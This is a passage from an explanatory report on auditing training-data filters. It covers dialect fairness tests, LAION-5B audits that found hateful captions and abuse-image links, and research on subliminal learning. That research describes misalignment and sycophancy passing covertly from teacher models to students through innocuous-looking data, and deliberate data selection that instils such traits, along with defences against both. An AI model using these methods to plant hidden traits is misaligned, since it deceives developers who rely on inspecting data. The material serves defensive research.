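Changing an invented child's name is harmless, but changing Marie Curie's name makes a biography false. Swapping two parties in a report of a real vote also makes the report false, so the political pair needs two true texts of similar quality. The last row is not a fair test if the developer's criteria specify one country's curriculum, because the country is then supposed to matter.

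Dialect is the hardest to vary well, because a language model may produce a caricature. Speakers of the dialect should write or check those versions. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on paired texts in mainstream and African American English, some translated by machine and some written by people. The models' agreement with human preferences was 4% lower on average for African American English.

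One of the other two kinds of test uses obvious cases. A clear lesson on photosynthesis should pass, and a list of shoes for sale should fail. The other kind makes a text worse and checks that its score falls, for example by replacing half of a lesson with advertisements or shuffling its sentences.

### Twelve flips in 400 pairs

The flip rate, *f*, is the share of pairs for which an edit that should not matter changes the keep-or-reject decision. Suppose the suite has 400 pairs and the decision changes in 12 of them. The flip rate is 3%. For a small percentage like this, Wilson's formula gives a better interval than the usual plus-or-minus calculation:

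[*f* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *n* = 400 and *z* = 1.96, the 95% interval is 1.7% to 5.2%.

The overall flip rate can hide a serious problem in one row. If each of the five rows in the suite has 80 pairs and all 12 flips involve dialect, the flip rate for dialect is 15%, with an interval of 8.8% to 24.4%. The other four rows have no flips, but with only 80 pairs each, their true flip rates could be as high as 4.6%.

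The direction of the flips helps distinguish bias from noise. If small edits affect a classifier at random, about as many flips should favor the first version as the second. The table shows how likely a split at least this uneven would be by chance.

| Only the first version kept | Only the second version kept | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 9 | 3 | 15% |
| 10 | 2 | 4% |
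| 11 | 1 | 0.6% |

These calculations assume the pairs are independent. If a developer makes 400 pairs by putting 20 pairs of names into each of 20 word-problem templates, one odd template could cause all 12 flips. Wang and Song allowed for this by resampling whole templates when they calculated their intervals.

The flip rate also depends on how many pages are near the threshold. FineWeb-Edu rounds its scores, so a page needs a score of at least 2.5 to pass. If a change of dialect lowers every score by 0.2, only pages that scored between 2.5 and 2.7 will flip, and a random sample of web pages contains few such pages. Developers can include more pages near the threshold, as long as they don't treat the resulting flip rate as an estimate for the whole pool. They should also report the average change in score, which would show this bias even if no page flipped.

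### Why a suite finds only what its authors thought to vary

A classifier that passes every test in the example suite could still be biased against pages about farming or pages written by children, because no pair varies the topic or the author's age. Röttger and colleagues make the same point about HateCheck, saying that a good result shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness. Varying one feature at a time can also miss combinations. A classifier might accept dialect in a story and formal English in a science lesson, but reject a science lesson in dialect.

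Having more people write tests helps. The team behind Microsoft's sentiment classifier had already tested it extensively, but found many new faults in about five hours with CheckList. The team also thought of tests that Ribeiro and colleagues had not, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou". In a separate two-hour study, participants given CheckList's list of language abilities and its templates found an average of 6.2 significant faults, while those given neither found 2.2.

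A test suite also has to be rebuilt for each language. For *MULTILINGUAL HATECHECK*, Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) had native speakers adapt the English statements to ten languages instead of translating them literally. They dropped the tests for reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of those languages, and added tests for spellings specific to Arabic and Mandarin.

Developers can get ideas for new pairs from other checks. For example, if reviewers find that a filter has rejected many good pages from hospital websites, pairs that differ only in medical vocabulary can test whether that vocabulary is the cause. Such findings are unlikely to reveal a fault that appears only on inputs known to an attacker.

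## What did outside audits of LAION-5B find?

People outside a development team can look for problems the developers never thought to test for, but only if they can access the data. LAION-5B, a public collection of image links and captions, is a well-documented case. It was made for training image models, but its makers selected and labelled the data with auxiliary data models, much as developers do with text.

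### What LAION claimed in 2022

*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how the non-profit LAION collected 5.85 billion pairs from Common Crawl. Each pair is a link to an image and its alt-text, a description that web pages provide for people who cannot see the picture. LAION filtered the pairs with CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers and gives similar lists to an image and a fitting caption. LAION kept English pairs with a similarity of at least 0.28 and all others with at least 0.26, which removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates.

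LAION tried to remove illegal images during collection, but it only tagged other harmful content, so that researchers could study it and users could choose their own thresholds. One of its classifiers gave each image a probability of being "unsafe", which mainly meant pornographic or sexualised. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier marked about 3% of images as unsafe.

*LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022), LAION's announcement of the dataset, reports that this classifier was 96.1% accurate on a balanced test set of 3,000 images. If half of those were unsafe, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate add up to 7.8%. Suppose the same rates hold for the whole dataset and 3% of it is unsafe. The classifier also flagged about 3%, so it would have missed about as many images as it wrongly flagged. It would therefore have missed 7.6% of the unsafe images, or about 13 million.

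Schuhmann and colleagues wrote that the tags "filter out almost all the unsafe results" and so give confidence that models trained on the data will not produce unexpectedly unsafe images. In the same paper, they warned against relying on the tags to create a "production-ready" subset and said that nobody should put models trained on the uncurated dataset into production. They also cited Stable Diffusion, a publicly available image generator trained on parts of LAION-5B, as evidence that the dataset is useful.

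### Hateful captions on images that passed

LAION's unsafe score depends only on the image. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) audited the captions. They compared LAION-400M, an earlier, smaller dataset, with the English part of LAION-5B. They drew 100,000 captions at random from each file in the two datasets, then used the open-source classifier pysentimiento to estimate the probability that each caption was hateful, targeted at a particular group or person, or aggressive.

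The team's hate content rate is the percentage of captions for which a probability exceeds a threshold τ:

rate(τ) = 100 × (number of captions with a probability above τ) / (number of captions sampled).

In the version below, a caption counts if any of its three probabilities is above 0.5. (The paper gives the same percentages for hateful speech alone, so it is unclear which of the two they measure.)

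| | LAION-400M | LAION-5B, English part |
|---|---|---|
| Captions sampled | 3.2 million | 12.8 million |
| CLIP threshold | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Hate content rate | 0.298% | 0.344% |
| 95% interval | 0.292% to 0.304% | 0.341% to 0.347% |
| Implied number in the whole set | 1.2 million | 8.0 million |

The rate is about 15% higher in the larger dataset. Birhane and colleagues report an increase of 12%, a deliberately cautious figure that compares the bottom of the larger dataset's interval with the top of the smaller one's. They conclude that scale makes hateful content worse, but acknowledge that the larger dataset's looser CLIP threshold may explain part of the increase. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of size.

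The narrow intervals understate the uncertainty in these rates because they cover only sampling error. If pysentimiento wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless captions, false alarms could account for most of the total. An earlier version of the paper, *ON HATE SCALING LAWS FOR DATA-SWAMPS* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), lists some captions with their scores. One is a joke begging readers to tell a man to burn his trousers, which scored 0.517 for aggression and would count toward the total. Human annotators could have estimated the share of false alarms by reading a few hundred flagged captions.

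Birhane and colleagues also checked whether LAION's image classifier had caught the pairs with hateful captions. Among images it flagged as unsafe, 6.25% had a caption that was probably hateful, compared with 0.24% of the images it passed. But it passed about 97% of all images, so more than half of the hateful captions belonged to images it passed. The team read examples and found captions about sexual violence against women paired with inoffensive pictures. The classifier had judged those pictures correctly, but LAION had no equivalent check on the text. Birhane and colleagues recommend filtering both images and text, and publishing raw scores from several detectors so that users can set their own thresholds.

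The earlier version also tested how models trained on the two datasets matched photographs of faces with labels. The model trained on the larger dataset chose "human being" over seven offensive labels about half as often as the other model. It matched Black men's faces with "criminal" about five times as often and Black women's about twice as often. This is evidence that the larger dataset produced a more biased model, but it does not show that hateful captions were the cause.

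### Matching links with known abuse images

In December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B included many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. Thiel worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studies the misuse of technology.

The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says that the researchers did not view any abuse images. They mainly compared hashes, which are short codes computed from a file. A cryptographic hash matches only identical files, while a perceptual hash also matches similar versions of an image. Microsoft's PhotoDNA service, which uses perceptual hashes, fetched images from the dataset's links and compared them with known abuse material. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection then confirmed matches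 where it could and ruled out false alarms. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children supplied cryptographic hashes, which Thiel compared with those in LAION's metadata. To look for abuse images not yet on any list, Thiel used a classifier from the child safety organisation Thorn and sent its strongest candidates to the Canadian centre.

Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that the work began with a tip from someone who had failed to get anyone to act. PhotoDNA found no matches in that person's sample. Thiel then used LAION's published scores, among other information, to decide which links to check first.

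The study found 3,226 suspected instances, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. According to LAION (2024), the study had validated 1,008 working links as leading to abuse material or likely abuse material, or one link in 5.8 million. An auditor would have to check about 17 million random links for a 95% chance of including one, so random sampling without the scores would have been impractical.

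LAION's classifier had labelled most of the abuse images Thiel found as sexual, with very high unsafe scores, but it only tagged images and did not remove them. LAION's separate filter for illegal content had missed them. That filter compared images with a list of keywords, some of which Thiel thinks were poorly chosen because they were legal concepts that an image model is not really trained to recognise. Thiel said LAION could have removed all the known images by working with a child safety organisation and checking hashes during collection.

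About 30% of the links Thiel checked were already dead, so he could not determine what those images were, although models may have trained on them. Thiel guessed that the true number of abuse images was two to five times the number he found.

### Withdrawal and Re-LAION-5B

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, a day before the report came out. In a statement that day, LAION (2023) said it had used "rigorous filters" to remove illegal content before release. It later complained that it learned of the findings from a journalist only one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Earlier notice would have let LAION remove the links sooner. But there had also been public warnings, as developers had been discussing at least some of the images in online forums since April, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data*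 (2023).

In August 2024, LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. To find the links to remove, it used 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works against child abuse images online, as well as hashes from Thiel. It compared these with hashes of its own images, so nobody at LAION had to open a suspect link. LAION had computed its own hashes in early 2023 to guard against links whose content changes after collection.

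| Source of the hashes | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 18 |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | 1,714 |
| Total reported by LAION | 2,236 |

The three rows add up to 2,861, more than the total of 2,236 links, presumably because some images were on more than one list. LAION removed all 2,236, including the 1,008 from the Stanford study. It calls this number a strict upper bound on links to material its partners knew about, because many of the links are probably dead. But the matching relied on cryptographic hashes, so it would have missed a known image that someone had resized or saved again. The lists also cannot include images that no organisation has found yet. LAION says the result refutes claims of many thousands of links, but the result is also compatible with the lower half of Thiel's range of about 2,000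 to 5,000.

Thiel had pointed out that if LAION removed only the 2,236 links, anyone with the old version could compare it with the corrected one and obtain a list of links to abuse images. LAION therefore left about 65 million pairs with high unsafe scores and suspicious keywords out of one version of Re-LAION-5B, and 176 million out of a stricter one. This hides the illegal links among millions of others, so people who still have the old dataset can safely use the difference to clean their copies.

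LAION, much more cautious than in its 2022 claims, concluded that even the best available filters cannot reliably keep out abuse images on their own. It recommended that developers get hash lists from expert organisations.

### Which images does CLIP filtering exclude?

All these audits examined the data LAION kept. LAION did not save the pairs that CLIP rejected, so nobody can directly check what the filter removed. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (*Who's in and who's out?*, 2024) studied CLIP filtering in DataComp, a benchmark for building image-text datasets that has a public unfiltered pool. They took 12.8 million pairs from the pool, kept the 30% with the highest CLIP similarity, as DataComp's developers had done, and compared retention rates across groups.

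CLIP filtering strongly favored English captions. In a random sample of 100,000 captions, 35.5% were in English, and the filter kept 48% of those. The overall retention rate was 30%, which implies that the filter kept only about 20% of the non-English captions and that English rose to about 57% of the filtered data. This is unsurprising, since CLIP was trained on English captions. Retention rates were also lower for websites with non-Western country domains than for Western ones. Among English captions alone, this gap was smaller and did not always appear, so language explains part of it.

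The team also found that CLIP filtering kept a smaller share of captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" than of captions with other identity words. Dodge and colleagues had found a similar pattern in C4's blocklist, but that list was meant to remove offensive text, whereas CLIP filtering is only meant to check whether a caption fits its image.

For images, the team used Amazon's face analysis software to estimate gender and age in about 11,000 pictures with a single face. The retention rate was 3.8 percentage points higher for faces that the software classed as male. Hong and colleagues call the result "exclusion amplification", because a group that was already smaller shrinks further. If *m* and *f* are the numbers of male and female faces before filtering, and *r*ₘ and *r*_f their retention rates, the ratio afterwards is

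(*m*/*f*) × (*r*ₘ/*r*_f).

Before filtering, there were 1.42 male faces for every female one. Filtering kept male faces at about 1.15 times the rate of female faces, which raised the ratio to 1.64. Under the age of 20, faces classed as female were more common and were kept at a higher rate, but the pattern reversed above that age.

The largest group did not always have the highest retention rate. The team used CLIP's representation to group faces by their similarity to reference photographs of people who had stated their race. Two thirds of the faces fell into the White group, which had the second-lowest retention rate. The Asian group had the lowest rate and the Black group had the highest.

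The filter caused these differences, but they do not show how many rejections were wrong. Websites about one group may have worse alt-text, and the filter is meant to remove captions unrelated to their images. The group labels are also estimates from biased software. Human annotators could review rejected pairs from each group and count the false rejections, or researchers could change only the identity word in a caption and see whether the pair still passes.

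### What outsiders need in order to check

Each audit depended on something that developers had chosen to publish.

| Public material | What it made possible |
|---|---|
| Captions | Birhane and colleagues could measure hateful text |
| Unsafe scores and their threshold | They could see which hateful captions belonged to images that had passed, and Thiel could decide which links to check first |
| Image links and hashes | Expert organisations could identify known abuse images |
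| DataComp's unfiltered pool | Hong and colleagues could measure what CLIP filtering removed |

Even so, auditors cannot trace the filter's biases to their source, because OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data. They also cannot tell from a public dataset which parts of it a company used or filtered out. Thiel said that the first Stable Diffusion models had trained on a broad selection of LAION-5B, including images with high unsafe scores. A spokesperson for Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, said that the company had filtered the LAION data before training.

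Publishing a dataset also doesn't guarantee that anyone will audit it. The Stanford study scanned only LAION-5B, as Fortune (2023) noted. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection later found abuse images in another public dataset, which had been available for download since June 2019.

Outsiders cannot run any of these checks on a corpus that is never published, so a lack of reported problems is no evidence that the corpus is clean, especially if it comes from the same public web. Thiel suspects that other image generators have the same problem to varying degrees, and argues for more openness about training data. But publishing LAION-5B gave anyone who downloaded it links to illegal images, and LAION could not recall the copies. It now asks people to state their affiliation before they can download Re-LAION-5B.

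Developers of closed datasets could still allow some outside checks. An expert organisation can look for known abuse images using only the hashes of a company's files. The other audits need more access, because nobody can tell from a hash whether a caption is hateful or whether a filter was right to reject it. For those, a company would have to let auditors read random samples of kept and rejected data along with their scores.

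## Can traits pass through generated data that looks clean?

The audits of LAION-5B looked for harmful content that a person or a classifier could recognise. But a student model can also acquire a trait from the teacher model that wrote its training data, even when the data has no visible connection with the trait. This is called subliminal learning. Nearly all the evidence for it comes from fine-tuning, in which researchers train an existing model a little further, often on only 10,000 examples. There is little direct evidence about pretraining, where a model starts from random weights and learns from trillions of tokens.

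### Number sequences from a teacher that favours owls

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, first described the effect, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026. Their main experiment has five steps:

1. Give a model a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation) telling it that it loves owls. This prompted model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers.
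3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Fine-tune the original model on the remaining answers, without the owl prompt, to get the student.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal in many different ways.

Gisler, He and Qiu note in *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026) that the student chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Cloud and colleagues compared their students with the original model and with a student trained on numbers from a teacher that had no animal prompt. The second control rules out training on just any model's numbers as the cause. The effect also appeared for other animals and for trees, but it was less consistent in open models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the team found it for only four animals.

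More worrying traits can also pass to the student. In one experiment, a teacher fine-tuned on insecure code had become broadly misaligned (prone to harmful answers on many subjects). It wrote step-by-step solutions to maths problems, and the team kept only those that were correct and whose reasoning looked harmless. A student trained on these still gave misaligned answers to open questions, while students of aligned teachers did not. Traits also passed through computer code, and misalignment passed through number sequences even after the team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

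Cloud and colleagues could not reliably find the traits in the data by asking language models to classify it, putting examples of it in a model's prompt, or reading it themselves.

The trait usually passes from teacher to student only if both come from the same base model. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o affected each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. Models with different names may therefore share a base.

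### A theorem about a shared starting point

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, one small enough step of gradient descent on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. This holds for any inputs, so the training data can be unrelated to the trait.

A simplified version of the argument, for a squared-error loss, shows why. Let the student start at the original weights and let the teacher's weights differ from them by a small amount δ. On a given input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*δ, where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. One training step with learning rate η changes the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*δ. The overlap between this change and δ is

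δ · (η*J*ᵀ*J*δ) = η‖*J*δ‖².

A square cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher. The overlap is zero only if the teacher's outputs on those inputs match the original model's. If the student starts from different weights, its derivatives have no fixed relation to δ, so the argument fails.

The theorem doesn't show how far the student moves or which of the teacher's traits will become noticeable. Real fine-tuning also takes many steps and uses sampled text instead of the teacher's exact outputs. Pretraining normally doesn't meet the theorem's condition of a shared starting point, because a new model starts from different random weights than the model that wrote its data. Developers do meet the condition when they fine-tune a model on text from another version of the same model.

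### A single steering vector or an artifact of LoRA?

Two papers from 2026 give different explanations of how the trait gets from the numbers into the student. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the effect to a steering vector, a direction in a model's internal activations that changes its behaviour when added to them. They measured how the animal prompt shifts the teacher's activations on average, and how fine-tuning shifts the student's. During training, the student's shift came to point in much the same direction as the teacher's. In a control student trained on ordinary numbers, the similarity stayed at about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction.

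They then removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing numbers, with the prompt still in place, and students acquired almost none of the preference. When they added the vector to a model that had no animal prompt, its numbers passed the preference on. Resetting a trained student's activations along its own learned direction removed more than half of the preference. The vector also helps predict which traits will pass on. In Qwen, adding it had no effect on the model's stated preference for four of 16 animals, and students did not acquire a preference for any of those four.

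Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on training with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The rank of this addition limits how many independent directions it can change. In their experiments, a preference passed on most strongly at a middle rank (8 for cats and 64 for eagles) and disappeared with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights.

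They also found that the effect depends on the system prompt. The table shows how often students of a wolf-loving teacher gave an answer containing "wolf", at rank 32.

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT's | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

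Rates are high only where a student was trained and tested with the same non-empty prompt. A developer who tested the student in the second row with Qwen's prompt would conclude that it has no preference for wolves.

In November 2026, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, showed that the dependence on rank came partly from the training settings. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for all ranks, but low ranks need a higher one. After Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest ranks passed the preference on most strongly. With 25,800 examples, a student trained at rank 1 named cats 87% of the time, and a fully fine-tuned one did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 different examples, full fine-tuning also passed the preference on strongly. (These are results at the learning rates that gave the strongest effect, so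 ordinary settings may give less.)

LoRA therefore makes the effect much easier to produce, but the effect can occur without it. The same experiments contradict a claim by Blank and colleagues that subliminal learning in language models needs an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. Plain gradient descent also produced the effect when training used 100,000 different examples, but it did not when training repeated 10,000 examples for the same number of steps.

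This doesn't rule out the steering-vector explanation, and some of Nief and colleagues' own results fit it. Below rank 64, a single direction in the weights that LoRA had learned was enough to reproduce most of the effect. Researchers could test the explanation decisively by taking a student that acquired the trait through full fine-tuning on 500,000 examples and resetting its activations along the learned direction. If the preference disappeared, a single vector would explain the effect with and without LoRA, whereas if it stayed, the vector would be a feature of low-rank training. Feng and colleagues found that the weight changes in such students are not concentrated in a few directions, but widely spread changes can still shift activations in one direction. Researchers could also check whether the shift in activations is present under a different system prompt. A constant vector would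 affect answers under any prompt, which is hard to reconcile with the table.

### Faithful paraphrases

Number sequences are unusual training data, but developers often use models to rephrase text, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron 3 Nano. Gisler and colleagues tested whether a preference can pass through paraphrases. They gave GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt to love one animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects such as microscopes. A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the team discarded those that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 and any that contained words related to the animal. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and compared it with a student trained on paraphrases from a teacher without an animal prompt.

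| Animal | Increase in preference (percentage points) | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | below 0.001 |
| Eagle | 11.1 | below 0.001 |
| Owl | 3.6 | 0.131 |
| Elephant | 2.6 | 0.002 |
| Wolf | 2.1 | 0.026 |

The teacher's preference passed to the student even when the sentences contradicted it. When a teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrased insults to dolphins, training on the paraphrases raised the student's preference for dolphins by 18.1 points. The same test with eagles produced an increase of 12.8 points. Paraphrases of the same insults by a neutral teacher had no significant effect, so frequent mentions of the animal are not the cause.

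When another model rechecked the accepted paraphrases of unrelated sentences, it rejected only about 2% of them. Human annotators did not check them systematically, so subtle differences in meaning could still explain part of the effect. The experiment also used the same model as teacher and student. The result is therefore a warning for developers who fine-tune a model on its own paraphrases, but weaker evidence about a corpus like NVIDIA's, where one model rephrases pages used to pretrain another.

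The result for owls shows that such a test needs more than 50 questions to distinguish a difference of 3.6 points from zero. Each student answered 50 questions 200 times each, for a total of 10,000 answers, but the *p*-value implies a 95% interval of about −1 to 8 points. The uncertainty comes from differences between questions, so collecting more answers to the same ones would barely help. With the same spread, about 85 questions would be enough, though the interval still wouldn't include variation between training runs.

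### Preference labels from a biased judge

A judge can influence a student without writing any of its training text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral student write five number sequences for each prompt. A judge prompted to love a certain animal scored each sequence by how well it fitted that prompt compared with a neutral one, then picked the best and the worst. The team trained the student on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. They also trained a student on the same pairs with the labels swapped.

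| Animal | Questions on which the student favoured the animal more than a control did | Same, with labels swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 80% | 2% |
| Lion | 96% | 4% |
| Panda | 44% | 28% |

If the labels had no effect, both figures should be around 50%. For cats and lions, swapping the labels on the same number sequences reversed the result, which shows that the labels carried the preference. For pandas, the labels had no clear effect.

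The judge's choices came from its internal probabilities, whereas most pipelines ask a judge to state its choice in text. When Magistrali and colleagues did this, the results were weak and inconsistent. With a judge biased only by its system prompt, the students with swapped labels favoured the target animal more often than the others did. The evidence that ordinary model-written labels pose a risk is therefore much weaker than the table suggests.

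### Selecting existing text can instil a trait

Logit-linear selection, which Aden-Ali and colleagues introduced in 2026, shows that a filter can pass on a trait that none of the documents expresses, even though the filter writes nothing itself. The method starts with an ordinary collection of preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. A model scores every pair by how much a description of the trait would strengthen its preference for the preferred answer. The researchers keep the highest-scoring pairs and train a student on them. No single pair needs to mention the trait, because the student can learn it from many pairs that each favor it slightly.

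In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used this method to select 25,000 of the 740,000 pairs in Tulu 2.5, a public dataset. They made one selection to increase sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and another to increase misalignment. Training on the selected pairs increased the trait more than training on a random subset did, both in the model that had scored the pairs and in students with other base models. Using a different base model therefore does not protect against this effect.

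The selection kept 3.4% of the pairs. Quality filters can be nearly as selective, since FineWeb-Edu's classifier keeps 8% of its pool. But the researchers chose the trait first, then selected pairs to produce it, so their results don't show how often a quality classifier instils a trait by accident. They also don't show whether selection works the same way on pretraining documents, which have no rejected answers to learn from.

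The result means that reading a filter's kept documents one by one may miss an effect that exists only in the selection as a whole. The natural control is a random subset of the same size from the same pool. Developers already train models on filtered and unfiltered text in ablation runs, so they could check those models for unexpected traits too. A small pretrained model may not answer questions well, but Feng and colleagues also use a measure that doesn't depend on answers. They give the model the start of a sentence, such as "My favorite animal is the", and record the probability of each animal as the next word. This probability starts to change before the model's answers do.

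### Tracing a trait to individual examples

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a certain behaviour, without relying on what the example appears to be about. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of it on number sequences, using three models and three animals for each. The most successful version, EK-FAC, approximates the influence of an example *z* on a target answer *q* by

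∇*L*(*z*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*q*),

where the two gradients show how training on *z* and on *q* would change the weights, and *H* describes how the loss curves. The score is high if both would push the weights in a similar direction, after allowing for curvature.

The team ranked the data by this score and trained one student on the top tenth and another on the bottom tenth. They divided the difference between the two students' preference rates by the full effect of training on all the data. A ratio of 1 means that ranking by attribution produced a difference as large as the full effect, and 0 means that it produced no difference.

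When EK-FAC ranked individual tokens, its scores ranged from 0.25 to 1.30 across the nine combinations of model and animal. When it ranked whole examples, three of the nine scores were indistinguishable from zero. Filters for training data usually remove whole documents, so the weaker result is more relevant to them. The other two versions had no significant effect in more than a third of the settings.

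Attribution also requires a target answer, so the tester must already suspect the trait. Another method, which looks for places where teachers with different traits would write different next tokens, usually did better at the token level. But it requires access to such teachers, which an outside tester is unlikely to have.

### Describing the hidden trait in words

Hu and colleagues developed a method, SALVE, that does not require a suspected trait. It looks for the system prompt that would make the training data most likely. Suppose a teacher wrote the data with a prompt *s*\*. The average loss of the original model on that data, when it has a prompt *s* instead, is

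*H* + *D*(*s*\*, *s*),

where *H* is the randomness in the teacher's answers and *D* measures how far the model's predictions with *s* are from those with *s*\*. *D* is never negative, and it is zero when *s* is the teacher's prompt. In theory, then, the data identifies the prompt, provided there is unlimited data and nobody has filtered it.

Because it is impossible to try every prompt, SALVE first optimises a string of numbers that takes the place of a prompt, then asks the model to put it into words, and builds up the best description sentence by sentence. In tests with number sequences for four animals, 18 of 20 descriptions named the right animal. A model prompted with one of these descriptions chose the animal 88% of the time on average, compared with 98% with the teacher's own prompt and 4% with no prompt. An earlier method that also asks the model for a description named the animal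 in 17 of 20 runs. Five other prompt optimisation methods, two of them tested in two variants, never named it.

SALVE also found the trait in data that had barely affected a student. Two Llama 3 models showed little sign of their teachers' preferences after standard fine-tuning, but they acquired them when Hu and colleagues added 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt or trained only the part of the model that represents input tokens. A clean result from one student therefore doesn't show that the data is safe under other training settings.

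When the preference pairs were selected for sycophancy or misalignment, almost every student model had at least one run out of three that produced a description pointing clearly to the trait. Descriptions from randomly chosen pairs almost never did. But the descriptions can include invented details, such as a warning about carbohydrates in one meant to capture sycophancy. A single prompt may also reflect only the strongest effect in a dataset. Hu and colleagues tested only data that researchers had built to have a hidden effect, so it is still unclear how useful the method is on ordinary training data.

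### Keeping only what several teachers agree on

Developers can also try to prevent transmission without finding the trait. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) start with datasets from different sources, all meant to teach the same skill. They fine-tune one teacher on each dataset, generate new answers from what the teachers have in common, and train a fresh student on these answers.

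One of their rules compares each teacher with the original model, one token at a time. Suppose the original model gives a token a probability of 2%, one teacher raises it to 6% and another leaves it at 2%. Averaging the teachers would give 4% and preserve half of the increase. The rule goes back to 2%, because only one teacher supports the change. If the teachers give 6% and 5%, it keeps the smaller increase and uses 5%. (It then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.)

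Both datasets in the subliminal learning test trained a model to end its answers with a joke. One also contained number sequences from a teacher model that favored pandas, and the other contained sequences from a teacher model that favored eagles. The final student added the joke marker to 86.17% of its answers, but its combined preference for pandas and eagles was only 0.55 percentage points above the original model's.

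Requiring sources to agree works only if more of them teach the wanted skill than share any one unwanted trait. In another experiment with four teachers, Narang and colleagues required at least three to agree. Out of 80 answers, 1 contained bad medical advice when one teacher had been trained on such advice, 13 when two had, and 36 when all but one had. Generators that descend from the same base model may share a trait, just as classifiers trained on one annotator's labels share that annotator's mistakes. Agreement between the generators would then preserve the trait.

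### Which tests belong on the student?

Reading and filtering generated data can catch factual errors, explicit statements of a trait and badly formatted text. To detect hidden traits, developers should test a student trained on the data. The same data can strongly affect one student and barely change another, so the test student should have the same base model, training method, amount of data and system prompt as the real one. It should be compared with a student trained in the same way on data from a neutral teacher or, when testing a filter, on a random selection of data.

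Direct questions alone can miss a trait. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal when answering everyday questions. A test should also cover related traits, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often acquire preferences related to the teacher's. Nief and colleagues found that some students of a teacher that preferred wolves named the wolverine.

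Behavioural tests can find only traits that someone thinks to ask about. For unknown traits, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, compare the weights of several students. One teacher writes datasets for different tasks, and each dataset trains a separate student from the same base model. The skills that the students learn vary from task to task, but the teacher's trait should change their weights in much the same way each time. If Δ̄ is the average change in weights and *S* describes how the changes vary between students, the estimated direction of the trait is proportional to

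*S*⁻¹Δ̄.

In the simplest case, this divides the average change in each direction by its variance. Suppose a skill has an average change of 10 with a variance of 25, and a trait has an average change of 1 with a variance of 0.01. The skill gets a weight of 0.4, while the trait gets a weight of 100 because its change is small but consistent.

Egan and colleagues tested this on ten tasks, estimating the direction from nine students and applying it to the tenth. Removing that direction from the tenth student's weight changes could eliminate the animal preference with almost no loss of performance on the task. Moving the weights much further in that direction made the student mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France, so a tester could discover the trait without guessing it first. The method always returns a direction, even if there is no trait,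 so someone has to check what that direction does. The experiments used only one model, at LoRA rank 8, and the method might miss a trait that appears only in certain situations.

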